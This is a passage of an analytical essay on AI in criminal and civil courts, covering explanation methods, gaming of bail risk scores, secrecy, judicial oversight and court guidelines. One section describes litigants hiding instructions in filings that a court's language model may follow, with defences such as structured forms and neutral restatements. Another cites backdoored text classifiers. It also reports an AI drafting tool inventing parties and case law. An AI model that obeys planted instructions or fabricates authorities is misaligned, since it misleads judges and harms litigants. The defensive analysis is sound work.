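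This would stop a supplier from switching reference populations when a particular defendant complains, but the supplier could still try out 50 specifications beforehand and propose the most flattering one. Hinns and colleagues stress that an auditor who reproduces an explanation learns only that the stated procedure can produce it, and nothing about the alternatives the supplier discarded. So the court or a regulator should write the specification, ideally before anyone sees how the system looks under each option. Goethals and colleagues similarly want governments to agree on methods with input from the people affected, and would require suppliers to disclose their methods and settings in the meantime.

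Which reference population to use is partly a legal question. A court that compares defendants only with other people who have prior arrests has decided, perhaps without noticing, that the explanation need not cover the effect of a prior arrest.

A specification is of little use if the supplier can quietly ignore it. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, describe a way to check compliance while the model stays secret:

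1. The supplier publishes a commitment, a string of characters that ties it to one set of model weights without revealing them.
2. The person affected sends a random number, which the software combines with the supplier's own to choose the altered cases that LIME will use.
3. The supplier returns the prediction, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. This is a piece of cryptographic evidence that the committed model and the agreed method produced the explanation.
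4. The person's software checks the proof without seeing the model.

In tests on neural networks with standard LIME, producing a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds, which is fast enough for a bail hearing. The second step prevents the supplier from rerunning LIME until it gets a convenient explanation. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers related work on proving that a supplier trained or tested a model as claimed.

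Such a proof stops the supplier from using one model for the score and another for the explanation. But if the agreed reference population or method is misleading, the explanation will be misleading too, and the proof will show only that the supplier computed it correctly. The proof also does not show whether the missed hearing in the defendant's file happened.

### Reporting several explanations together

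A court could instead require the supplier to report several methods or several reference populations. In the four-score example this works very well. A lawyer who sees the first two rows of the table of reference populations can work out all four scores:

- The reference groups score 10 and 20, which gives the scores for people with neither fact and with arrests only.
- Adding the two shares in either row to that reference group's score gives the defendant's score of 60.
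- Arrests have a share of 20 in the first row, which is the average of the 10 points they add on their own and the points they add to missed hearings. They must therefore add 30 to missed hearings, so someone with missed hearings only scores 30.

She can then see for herself that removing the arrests would halve the score, so the supplier gains nothing from the row in which arrests contribute 0.

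Unfortunately, this works only because the model is so simple. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, asked when an explanation tells its recipient anything about how a model treats other people. Let $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ be all the models that the recipient considers possible and that would give this person this prediction. Let $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ be those that would also give the same explanation. The explanation is informative if there is some chance that, on a random sample *S* of other people,

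$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S$$

The explanation must rule out at least one pattern of predictions on the sample that was possible without it. Günther and colleagues proved that Shapley shares and ordinary counterfactuals fail this test if the model could be arbitrarily complicated. Suppose the explanation is that the bail defendant would have scored 38 without his missed hearing. If the defendant knows nothing about the model's complexity, he cannot safely conclude anything about how it would score a man one year older with the same record.

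Collecting any number of additional explanations from the same method doesn't help. Günther and colleagues did not test combinations of different methods, which might do better. But a judge who receives four conflicting charts has to choose among them, and could easily pick the one that matches what she already thinks. Reporting results from several methods mainly prevents the supplier from hiding the disagreement between them.

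The test is strict because it counts only what a recipient can rule out with certainty, and real models seldom behave as erratically as the proofs allow. The proofs also assume inputs that vary continuously, so they do not apply directly to a score built from a few yes-or-no facts. The positive results may matter more to courts. Explanations become informative once the recipient knows that the model is simple, for example that it is a decision tree with a limited number of steps. A counterfactual is also informative if it is guaranteed to be the nearest one, because everyone closer to the defendant must get the same result as he did. Most software searches only for a fairly near counterfactual, but with nine yes-or-no facts a program could check all 512 combinations and guarantee the nearest. If the court also fixed a measure of distance and a rule for ties, the supplier could not choose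 which counterfactual to give.

### Testing the model directly

An independent expert who recomputes an explanation can catch false reports, coding errors and unusual settings. Bordt and colleagues accept that full access to the code and training data makes such checks possible. But the expert still cannot say which explanation is correct, so if she prefers LIME and the supplier prefers SHAP, the court will have two experts who each present their own explanation.

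They also point out a problem with auditing explanations. To check whether an explanation matches a model, the expert must be able to run the model, and she could then ignore the explanation and test the decisions directly. In the four-score example, four runs reveal the entire model, so no attribution could add anything. To look for discrimination in a larger system, she could run it on data she chose herself and compare its results for different groups.

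Direct tests let the defendant's lawyer, rather than the supplier, choose the questions. She can delete the arrests, change the defendant's age or correct the missed hearing, and see the new score. The limits on pooled explanations don't apply in the same way, because she can create the cases she wants to test instead of waiting for similar defendants. But she has to think of the right tests. Changing the defendant's race won't change the score if race is not an input, even if the model relies on a postcode closely associated with race. The supplier might also give her a different version of the model from the one that scored her client, but a cryptographic commitment would prevent this.

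Bordt and colleagues go too far, I would say, only if their point means that explanations are useless to an examiner.

A model with 26 yes-or-no inputs has about 67 million possible input combinations, and an explanation can suggest which ones to try first. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026), which calls explanations "useful traces, not certificates", gives some evidence that they can help in this way. It studied language models that classify texts and explain their classifications, after someone had tampered with the models so that certain texts would get a chosen label. The explanation often stopped matching the text, and a check that needed only one query detected the mismatch. The check worked less well when the tampering covered the explanation too.

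*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes a legal right to test a system by submitting altered inputs and seeing the results, without seeing the model. Stewart collected 168 legal disputes about algorithmic decisions in 19 countries. Among those that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases where they had at least partial access to evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they had none.

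The gap is striking, but it doesn't show that access helps challengers win. Stewart warns that selection effects almost certainly explain much of it, since people with strong cases may be better at getting evidence. One researcher coded all the cases, and in borderline ones counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. Such challengers are likely to win more often anyway. Fairness is a stronger argument for a right to test, and it is the one Stewart makes.

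### Confidential access under a court order

Suppliers often refuse tests and inspections because the model is a trade secret. A court can meet this objection by ordering access on condition that the expert keeps the details confidential. Similarly, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* lets a court or data protection authority examine secret material and balance the interests. Such an order also gives the expert more access to the model than the people affected will ever have, which Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think an effective auditor needs.

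When access is confidential, the defendant has to rely on someone else's account of the evidence. His lawyer may be unable to discuss the model's weights with him, although he is the most likely to notice that an input is wrong. A judge who examines the material alone may not know what to look for. Bordt and colleagues add that a proper inspection of a large system takes a lot of skilled work, and few defendants could pay for it.

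Timing is another problem. Stewart notes that parties usually get access to evidence only after formal proceedings begin, a stage many people never reach. In a bail case, a month-long inspection could keep the defendant in jail for that month. It would make more sense for the court to commission one inspection before it buys the system, repeat it after each update and give the findings to every defendant. Lawyers would then need only a quick way to test their own clients' files.

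### What readable models leave to the supplier

An interpretable model removes most of the opportunities for manipulation described here. If the court publishes the four scores, nobody has to choose an explanation method or a reference population, and a lawyer can answer her own questions by subtraction. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this where interests conflict. Goethals and colleagues also leave the question to future work.

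The supplier still chooses the model. The original and alternative bail models are equally readable and make the same suggestions, but one gives a person with prior arrests 20 points and the other gives 35. A supplier could pick whichever is easier to defend, and could also influence the result through the training data or the definition of a "missed hearing". But the lawyer can see the 35 points and ask the supplier to justify them.

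## Can litigants game a system once it explains itself?

Readable points also help the people the system scores. A lawyer who knows that a model subtracts points for something her client can produce will advise him to produce it. Companies and governments often cite this as a reason to keep such systems secret.

Whether the advice does any harm depends on what the client does with it. Suppose the software in the bail case scores the defendant partly on employment and past attendance. His lawyer might argue that he missed his hearing because he was in hospital, which is a legitimate argument for a court to hear. The defendant might attend every hearing from now on, which would improve his score and also lower the risk. He might get his cousin to write a letter offering him a job he will never start, which would improve only his score. Somebody might also add a sentence to his filing that is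 meant for the software rather than the judge.

*The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) defines gaming as a deliberate change that affects an algorithm's estimate without changing the quality it is meant to measure. For example, strapping a fitness tracker to a dog improves the reading but not the owner's health, while exercising more improves both. By this definition the cousin's letter is gaming and regular attendance is not. Some conduct falls in between, such as taking a real job and leaving it a week after the hearing.

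### The employment letter

Suppose that 80 of every 100 defendants would return to court if released. Before anyone knows that the software counts employment letters, 70 per cent of the defendants who would return file one, compared with 20 per cent of those who would not. The letter is a useful signal because it is 3.5 times as common among those who would return. Once lawyers learn how much weight the software gives the letter, the shares rise to 75 and 60 per cent, and the letter is only 1.25 times as common among those who would return.

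| | Before disclosure | After disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Letters from the 80 who would return | 56 | 60 |
| Letters from the 20 who would not | 4 | 12 |
| Ratio of the two rates | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| People with a letter who would return | 93% | 83% |
| People without a letter who would return | 60% | 71% |

The percentages follow from a simple rule:

odds of returning, given a letter = odds before seeing the letter × ratio

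The odds start at 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. The letter used to raise them to 14 to 1 and now raises them only to 5 to 1.

If nobody updates the software, it will keep treating people with letters as 93 per cent likely to return. If a court released all of them, 12 people would fail to come back instead of 4. If the supplier updates it, the honest letters lose most of their value too. Bambauer and Zarsky describe this as people who do not game a system subsidising those who do. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, add that a judge may notice when everyone starts wearing a suit to court and stop reading anything into it, whereas a model gives the same result for the same input until somebody changes the model.

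Disclosure also does some good in this example, because four people who would have returned anyway now file a letter they had not known to file. The table assumes that nobody's behaviour changes. If four of the eight new letters from the other group came from people who took real jobs, and the jobs kept them in touch with the court, 84 defendants would return instead of 80, and 89 per cent of people with letters would return. The number of letters would be the same in both cases, so a court cannot tell from a rise in letters alone whether people are gaming the system or improving.

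### Inputs that resist gaming

Cofone and Strandburg use signalling theory, a branch of game theory, to work out which inputs people will fake. A signal stays informative if it is easy to produce for people who have the quality it is meant to show and hard for people who don't. An employee who says "I'll work very hard if you promote me" gives the employer no information, because anyone can say it. A letter from a cousin is nearly as easy to produce, but six months of payslips are hard to produce without working for six months.

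Verification makes faking harder. Suppose the eight extra letters from people who would not return are all false, and court staff phone the employers and catch six of them. That leaves 6 letters from this group of 20, or 30 per cent. The ratio recovers from 1.25 to 2.5, even though everyone still knows how much the letter counts. It would rise further if some people expected the phone call and did not file.

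Inputs that are already fixed, such as the defendant's age and his missed hearing, are hard to game even without checks. A person could in principle read a scoring sheet before any arrest and avoid convictions and missed hearings to keep his score low, but Cofone and Strandburg point out that this would probably lower his real risk too.

These protections have drawbacks. Bambauer and Zarsky warn that if designers rely more on things people cannot easily change, such as postcode, income or occupation, the errors may shift onto people who live in poor neighbourhoods or have badly paid jobs. Verification can also be unfair, since a defendant paid in cash may have a real job but an employer who will not confirm it. If a court dropped the letter altogether, a young man with a bad record might lose the only input that could show his life had changed.

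### Is secrecy a good defence?

Bambauer and Zarsky list secrecy as one of several ways to counter gaming, along with making the model more complex, changing it often and collecting more data, but they do not recommend it in every case. They see some value in gaming, because it gives people a little control over how others judge them, but they expect it to reduce accuracy in most cases. For example, if prisoners learn which answers indicate low risk on a psychopathy test that many parole boards use, the results become noisy and parole decisions more or less haphazard.

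Cofone and Strandburg think that officials and companies exaggerate the danger. They divide a typical system into three steps and ask what a person could exploit at each:

- **From life to data.** The system records facts such as arrests and jobs. Most of these come from official or third-party records that the person cannot alter, so showing him his own data is fairly safe.
- **From data to prediction.** The system combines the facts into an estimate, such as the chance of a new arrest. A person may be able to change some of the facts, but he needs to know how the system combines them, and he may have to change several at once.
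- **From prediction to decision.** The court treats the chance of arrest as a stand-in for something else, such as the chance of a violent crime. Nobody can game that choice, so the court should normally publish it.

They therefore favour partial disclosure. A court could publish the list of inputs without their weights, much as Canadian banks do for mortgages. Yoo (2024), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, argues that disclosure should also cover the system's training data. That seems safe too, since a defendant cannot change past defendants' records.

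Their most telling point is that the inputs easiest to game, those only loosely connected to the outcome, are also the ones a supplier would least like to defend in public. A supplier who says that disclosure would ruin its model may therefore be right about the gaming and still be using secrecy to hide a weak model. A court could reasonably ask which inputs the supplier is worried about, and why the model depends on them.

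Secrecy also protects a system unevenly. Bambauer and Zarsky describe American police guidelines for spotting drug couriers on highways, which listed as signs a single key on the keyring, fast-food bags and an air freshener. Large smuggling operations could work out such rules from the experience of many drivers, while innocent motorists had no reason to learn them. Similarly, a law firm that sees hundreds of bail scores can probably infer that employment letters matter, while a defendant who represents himself sees only one score. Keeping the letters' weight secret would therefore limit the advantage of exploiting it to clients of experienced lawyers.

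Cofone and Strandburg make the stronger case about risk scores built from a few recorded facts. Their reasoning works less well for language models, which they were not writing about. They expect complexity to protect a system because people cannot work out what to change, but a litigant can influence a language model without understanding it. She can try several drafts on a similar commercial model and file the one that gets the best response. Secrecy would not prevent this either, unless the court's model behaved very differently from commercial ones.

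### Hiding the grounds from a party

Even if secrecy kept a score accurate, a court would still have to justify using grounds that the defendant cannot see. Secrecy is harder to justify for a bail score than for a tax audit score, because a bail score can be part of the reason a person is in jail. The US Internal Revenue Service keeps secret both the formula that helps it choose which returns to audit and the scores it produces, and at least one judge has accepted that releasing a score could help people avoid an audit. But the formula only selects people for a closer look, and a taxpayer can still contest any resulting tax bill.

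Cofone and Strandburg call explanation a core requirement of due process when the government makes a decision. Bambauer and Zarsky agree that due process limits secrecy in criminal cases. American police have to document and explain the basis for every arrest and most searches, even though criminals learn from the explanations, so the law already accepts some gaming so that suspects can challenge the police. Bambauer and Zarsky also quote *Perry v. New Hampshire* (2012), in which the US Supreme Court said that the constitution protects defendants from unreliable evidence by giving them the means to persuade the jury to discount it. Defendants cannot persuade a jury to discount a factor if they don't know the system used it.

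The objection is strongest when the hidden factor is decisive. Suppose an employment letter would have lowered the defendant's score from 60 to 35 and changed the software's suggestion from detention to release. If he has a job and nobody told him that a letter mattered, he may stay in jail because he lacks a document he could have obtained in an afternoon. *Gardner v. Florida*, which concerned confidential sentencing information, supports disclosure, while *State v. Loomis*, which let the supplier keep its weights secret, supports secrecy.

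Publishing the inputs without the weights would show every defendant that he should file the letter, but would otherwise leave him in roughly Loomis's position. This compromise therefore works better for public debate about a system than for a challenge to one decision. It would be fairer to let each defendant test changes to his own file and have the court monitor how well the letter predicts outcomes. Every few months, staff could compare how often released defendants with and without letters came back, and reduce the letter's weight if the gap had narrowed. The score would be somewhat wrong between updates, but that seems a smaller harm than jailing people on grounds they cannot answer.

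### When a language model reads the filings

Risk tools use a handful of recorded facts, but language models read whatever the parties write. The model receives the court's instructions and the party's filing as text, and it may fail to keep the two apart. If the filing contains something that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it instead of analysing it, and the judge may then read a recommendation that one of the parties effectively wrote. Sadhu and colleagues, who audited language models by swapping the legal authorities in questions, also found that small models often followed an instruction placed in the facts of the case.

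Writing a message to software is not dishonest in itself. In December 2026 Reason reported that a federal judge in Illinois had put a note in an opinion for "any AI agent reading this order". Anyone who opened the opinion could see the note, but when a party hides such a message, the other side has no chance to respond to it.

Litigants could also influence a system through material outside their filings. Bambauer and Zarsky mention litigants who edited Wikipedia entries to influence how a court would define a term in their case. A legal research tool that searches the web could pick up such edits, so safeguards have to cover outside sources as well as the parties' documents.

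The court's system should label every filing as material to analyse and instruct the model that nothing in it can change the task. This may not always work, so the court should also limit what the model can do. One component could read the filing and fill in a fixed form, with boxes for the date of the missed hearing, the reason given and the page where it appears. A separate component would then work only from the form. The form would have no box for an instruction to recommend release, but it could still include a false statement about a hospital stay. The system should also read only the text that a person would see on the page, so that the judge and the software use the same document.

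Both sides should get the documents the model read, the court's instructions to it and everything it produced. A prosecutor who sees that the model relied on a letter from the defendant's cousin, for example, can phone the cousin's firm to check it. Opponents have a reason to look for tricks, and they have knowledge of the case that an automatic filter lacks. This safeguard is weaker when one side has no lawyer, and it fails when only one side is before the court. Some litigants will also use the disclosed instructions to draft more persuasive filings, but if the instructions were secret, neither side could object to bias in them.

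**Compare the output with a neutral restatement.** This check tests whether the model responded to the facts or to the way a party presented them:

1. A court official writes out the facts in plain language, without argument or anything addressed to the software.
2. Both parties correct mistakes and omissions.
3. The court runs the system on the original filings and again on the restatement.
4. If the two outputs differ, the judge looks for the passage that made the difference.

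Innocent rewording also changes some verdicts, as it did in the audit by Sadhu and colleagues, so a different output does not prove that anybody cheated. Suppose 10 of every 100 filings contain material that misleads the model, and restating them changes the output for all 10. If ordinary rewording also changes the output for a fifth of the other 90, the court will see 28 changed outputs, 18 of them innocent. The judge should therefore not accuse a party on this evidence, but can safely give the output little weight, because it depends on phrasing whether or not anyone intended that.

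The check also misses false facts, which only verification can catch. If the cousin's letter is convincing, the official will copy the job offer into the restatement, and both outputs will be wrong in the same way.

A party gains much less by influencing the software if the judge reads the original documents and forms a view from them. The judge may also notice a sentence that makes no sense as an argument to a human reader, or a hospital record that the software's summary left out. In a bail case the documents may run to only a few pages, but in a large commercial dispute the judge cannot read everything. The judge could then read the passages the model relied on and those that each party marks as important. The model's citations alone would not be enough, because a misleading filing may have affected which passages it cited.

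### People without lawyers

A system that reads prose may reward good drafting even when nobody is trying to game it. Lou and Shin (2026) point out in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that the main tests of legal AI use questions that lawyers have already edited to put the relevant facts in order and remove the irrelevant ones. The results therefore provide little evidence of how a model handles a filing by someone without legal training.

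Lou and Shin report that about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in American state courts each year involve at least one party without a lawyer. In New York eviction cases in 2013, 98 per cent of tenants had no lawyer. According to a survey of American federal judges and court clerks, filings by people without lawyers often bury important facts in a long story or leave them out.

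Language models have trouble with facts that are buried or missing. Lou and Shin cite research in which models used information less well when it appeared in the middle of a long text than at the beginning or end. In another study, models given incomplete requests silently assumed the missing facts 41.1 per cent of the time. If the bail defendant writes four pages about his family and mentions the hospital once on page three, the model may overlook it. If he forgets to mention it, the model may assume he had no excuse.

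Lou and Shin also ran a small experiment with questions from LEXam, a collection of law school exams. They degraded the questions in two ways to resemble the writing of people without lawyers, and three models performed worse. Exam questions are not court filings, so the experiment does not show how many real cases would come out differently. Lou and Shin focus mainly on people who ask AI for legal help, but a court's own tool would receive the same kind of writing.

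Human judges are also influenced by how a claim is drafted. In an experiment that Lou and Shin describe, retired judges compared claims that lawyers and lay people had drafted from the same facts, without knowing who had written which. They rated the lay claims lower overall, with exceptions in both directions. But a judge at a hearing can ask the defendant why he missed his court date, while a system that reads only the file must rely on what he wrote.

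Chatbots can fix spelling and structure for everyone, but Lou and Shin expect the larger benefit to go to people who already know which facts to supply, so better models could widen the gap between litigants. People without lawyers are also less able to spot a chatbot's mistakes, and courts have already received filings from them that cite invented cases.

A court can test for this before it buys a system. It could take 200 sets of facts, have a lawyer and a lay person each draft a filing from every set, and count how often the system's output differs within a pair. The neutral restatement should make such differences less frequent, because it puts both parties' facts into the same plain style. It cannot supply a fact that the defendant never mentioned, so someone at the court still has to ask him why he missed the hearing.

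## How can a judge remain in charge of the decision?

At a bail hearing, the person who can act on the defendant's answer is usually the judge. She is in charge of the decision only if she is really able to release him when his answer convinces her, even if the software suggested detention.

A judge needs the authority to depart from the software's output without asking permission. A court can grant that authority in one sentence, but it achieves little if she has no time to use it. Suppose she has 40 bail cases in a three-hour session, or four and a half minutes for each. In the earlier example, checking the record of a missed hearing was worth up to 2.7 minutes of her time. Spending that long would leave less than two minutes to hear both lawyers and decide. She also needs enough information to find fault with the output, including the facts the software used and what it left out.

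The reasons have to be hers too. Zoltán Turbék, an expert on AI regulation, recommends that they be "the judge's own intellectual product". This can't require her to write every word, since judges have long adopted passages from clerks' drafts and lawyers' arguments. A more workable test is whether she could defend the reasons to a lawyer who disputes them and would still accept them if the software had suggested release.

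### The judge as overseer under Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act partly addresses this. As reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 14 AI Act*, it requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. A summary by VDE, a German engineering association, adds that overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. The court must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Like those in Article 13, these duties will apply to judicial tools from 2 December 2027.

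The judge who reads an AI system's output is the obvious person to oversee it, but *Judges-in-the-loop?* (Banks, 2026) considers the skills, motivations and biases that judges bring to this role and concludes that it is too big for them alone.

One difficulty is that a judge sees too few cases to notice when a score's link to outcomes has changed. Suppose 30 per cent of released defendants with a certain score used to miss a hearing, and now 40 per cent do. A judge who follows 50 of them would expect 20 missed hearings instead of 15. But even if the rate had stayed at 30 per cent, she would see 20 or more about one time in 12. A court that pooled 5,000 cases would almost certainly detect the change.

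*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) argues that judges may lack full control over these systems, so dedicated bodies should share the responsibility. Such a body could find a wrong weight in a tool or withdraw a bad tool. It would not know that a particular defendant was in hospital, so the judge still has to check the individual case.

The Act also requires suppliers to make overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe responsibility for reducing this bias as divided asymmetrically between suppliers and users. A supplier could perhaps comply by putting a warning on the screen, but a judge who knows about the bias can still rely too much on the output.

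*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests that range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist would confirm that the judge's screen has an override button, but finding out whether she uses it at the right times would take an experiment with planted errors.

### Can anyone oversee the overseer?

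Judicial independence means, among other things, that nobody may tell a judge how to decide a case. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court*, a German ministry concludes from this that a human must make the final decision and answer for it personally. Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts, adds that judges must not be obliged to use AI or adopt its proposals. It also notes that the executive usually controls the money for court systems. In a criminal case, the government could therefore be paying for the software that advises the judge while its own prosecutor argues for detention.

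Judicial independence can conflict with oversight as well as with automation. To find out whether judges over-rely on a score, someone has to record how often they follow it. But if a court president tells a judge that she departs from the score twice as often as her colleagues, she may reasonably take this as pressure to conform.

The judiciary could run the oversight body itself and publish only combined figures for all judges. That would protect individual judges, but it would also hide any judge who accepts every AI suggestion. Training exercises with planted errors might help with this problem, provided that no one else sees a judge's results.

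### A defensible reason to agree

Even when nobody monitors her statistics, a judge may find it safer to agree with the software. *Escaping the “Interpreter’s Trap”* argues that following a high risk score gives her a scientific-looking justification, while departing from it leaves her personally responsible for explaining why. An explanation such as "prior arrests" makes agreeing even easier because it gives her a respectable reason to repeat, though she may understand the model no better than before.

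A software suggestion could change a judge's decision without changing her estimate of the risk. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a defendant will miss his next hearing if she releases him. If he does miss it, she expects 10 units of blame if the software had suggested detaining him, or 3 units if it had suggested release. Her expected blame for releasing him is therefore 2 units in the first case and 0.6 in the second. If the extra work and discomfort of detaining him are as bad for her as 1 unit of blame, she will follow the suggestion either way.

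An explanation can make a judge more or less likely to detain a defendant. A ready-made paragraph about prior arrests makes it easier for the judge to detain him. If the explainer instead shows that the score depends on a hearing he missed while in hospital, and the judge can put this on record, her blame for a bad outcome might fall from 10 units to 4. Her expected blame for releasing him is then 0.8, and she releases him.

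*Escaping the “Interpreter’s Trap”* uses a conceptual case study of COMPAS, so it identifies an incentive but does not measure how strongly judges respond to it. The field evidence suggests that many judges resist it. The judge in the Wisconsin trial rejected almost half of the PSA's recommendations for cash bail, so a strong fear of departing from them seems unlikely. The Utah judges mostly rejected recommendations for release without cash bail, which looks more like fear of being blamed for a release, whatever the software recommends.

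Neither trial tested whether adding an explanation makes it harder for a judge to disagree with a score, so that claim remains plausible but unproven. In the meantime, an explainer could show the strongest reasons to doubt the score as prominently as the reasons for it.

### Is AI harmless if it only assists?

Software that assists a judge may get less testing than software that decides alone, even though many courts and scholars treat assistance as the safe option because a human still decides. A court that planned to let software jail people by itself would presumably demand very strong evidence that it worked. The same court might accept weaker software if a judge is supposed to catch its errors. If she misses them, she imposes the weaker software's decision on the defendant and takes the blame for it.

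People are also bad at monitoring automated systems. They become less alert when they watch a system that is usually right, and they lose skills they stop practising. Most of the evidence concerns flying, driving and medical diagnosis, so applying it to judges is partly guesswork. Monitoring is hardest when the machine does something its overseer does badly, which is also when its help seems most attractive. For example, a judge who cannot tell whether a witness is lying has little chance of spotting the mistakes of software that is supposed to detect lies.

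In the LSAT experiment, students who saw the AI's explanations did better than the AI alone, so assistance is not always worse than automation.

A court can avoid some of the problem by giving software tasks that are separate from the judge's reasoning, such as scheduling hearings or removing names from judgments, and testing how well it does them. Summarising is harder to separate from that reasoning, because the software has to choose which facts to leave out. When a judge and software draft reasons together, nobody can tell afterwards which parts of the decision came from the judge. For such tasks, it would be more honest to choose openly between the judge and the software than to use both and call the result a human decision.

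If judges consult a language model, the design of its interface matters. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman criticise ordinary chat windows for hiding the randomness in a model's answers. They recommend tools that store many answers to the same question and display them together. A judge who sees that 12 of 20 runs recommended detention will probably be less impressed than one who sees a single confident paragraph. They also warn that uncertain judges may rely on AI more in hard cases, where it may be more likely to fail.

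### Where courts draw the line

Quebec's four levels of court have some of the strictest guidelines on judges' use of generative AI. Their joint text of 31 August 2026, the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, advises judges against using it for legal reasoning, assessing evidence or credibility, deciding the outcome, or drafting any part of the reasons. This advice would apply to the judge in the bail case as follows.

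| Task | Position under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Translating a speech she has written | She may consider it |
| Making a timeline from facts she has already picked out | She may consider it |
| Summarising the defendant's statement | Only if the summary is purely descriptive |
| Correcting the grammar of her draft judgment | Not a permitted use |
| Judging whether his hospital story is credible | Ruled out |
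| Drafting reasons for detention | Ruled out |
| Consulting the risk score | Not covered, because a statistical score is not generative AI |

Even the permitted uses come with conditions that make them much less useful. The judge may not give the tool confidential or identifying data, or her notes on a pending case, and she must check everything it produces against the source.

The guidelines are presented as recommendations, although one passage says that AI "must not" be used for the excluded tasks. The chief judges sound firmer in their press release, the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), which says that generative AI cannot do even part of the work of judging. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) is more cautious than Lee's account, reporting only that the judge whose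 decision cited non-existent case law may have used AI.

The hardest distinction to apply is between descriptive and normative selection. A tool may report what a witness said and in what order, but only the judge may decide what is relevant. Yet any summary shorter than the statement omits something. If the tool leaves out a hospital visit mentioned on page three, it has in effect treated the visit as irrelevant, and the judge will notice only if she reads that page herself.

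The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) describes a more relaxed experiment, in which 22 volunteer judges tried nine AI tools over 14 weeks, mainly for revising text, translation and legal research. The rules excluded the "final drafting" of judgments but seem to have allowed help with earlier drafts. Millán's *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project* (2025) reported that the pilot covered draft judgments.

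In the final survey, 84 per cent of the 19 respondents considered AI compatible with judging if it is clearly governed. The pilot had no control group, and the judges' approval does not show whether the tools influenced their decisions. According to the report, several judges were already using consumer chatbots on their own. The new guidelines may reduce this use or lead judges to hide it.

Other courts allow more. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas Germany* (2026) reports that German courts use AI for summaries and limited drafting help but reject automated decisions. The Australian Academy of Law's *Commentary on John Tasioulas* describes a Chinese court platform that analyses the case and prepares a draft judgment, which the judge reviews and signs. According to a news report from April 2025, the platform had been used in more than 15,000 cases and had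 improved efficiency by nearly 40 per cent. These figures would be more informative with the share of drafts that judges changed or rejected, because a court can save a lot of time by giving up control if its judges sign almost every draft.

International guidance is broader. UNESCO (2024) surveyed people who work in the justice system about their use of AI, then consulted judges, lawyers and the public on draft guidelines for courts. Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe guarantee access to a human judge and say that results from generative AI are never binding. The second rule would change little in the bail case, since the software's suggestion is already non-binding.

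### What an appeal can catch

On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, took a case away from Judge Henry Wingate, who had blocked a Mississippi law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. His first order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties and attributed to the law four phrases that do not appear in it (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*). It also cited declarations from four people who, in the opinion's words, "may not even exist". A corrected version still cited a non-existent case.

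The opinion relies on Wingate's own account of how AI was involved. In a letter, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, a generative AI tool, as a drafting assistant, and that his chambers had posted an early draft without the usual review. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) reports that the opinion also says the district court "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent" ignored and manipulated the governing law. The panel imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the Mississippi law is constitutional.

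The fabrications were easy to prove because each one contradicted something outside the order, such as the list of parties or the text of the law. Undue influence on a judge's thinking is harder to prove. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one appeal judge asked whether the panel could be confident that the invented citations had not swayed the decision. Wingate's letter says that the mistakes did not affect the core legal reasoning, but nobody else can check that. In the bail case, an appeal court would catch an invented precedent, but it would not detect that the judge had stopped considering a curfew after seeing the 60.

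Appeals also depend on records. Wingate had removed the first order from public view, and the panel called itself "lucky" that the state had attached a copy to a later filing. The appeal ruling came 15 months after that order, which is far too long to wait for someone in jail before trial.

Rules that apply only to judges would not have covered Judge Wingate's clerk. In a Canadian Lawyer survey, *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*, only three courts said they had rules on clerks' use of generative AI. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft and attach printed copies of the cited cases. This should catch invented cases but not a biased selection of real ones.

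According to The Tribune's *AI’s use in legal decisions poses major risks*, Quebec's Superior Court in April 2026 annulled an arbitration award that rested on non-existent authorities and held that an arbitrator cannot delegate the decision to anyone else, including a language model.

### A procedure for the bail case

A court could make the judge's control easier to exercise, and easier to review, with a fixed order of steps:

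1. The judge reads the file and hears both lawyers before she sees any output. She writes a short note: probably release with a curfew and phone reminders, but find out why he missed the hearing.
2. She opens the output and its explanation, and learns that the software would not have suggested detention without the missed hearing.
3. Both parties receive everything she has seen, including the recorded facts and any text from a language model.
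4. The parties respond. The defence lawyer produces a hospital record for the day of the hearing, and the prosecutor has a chance to check it.
5. The judge decides and writes reasons that would satisfy the bail statute even if someone deleted every mention of the software.
6. The court stores her note, the inputs, the version of the model, the output, the explanation, the responses and the final reasons.

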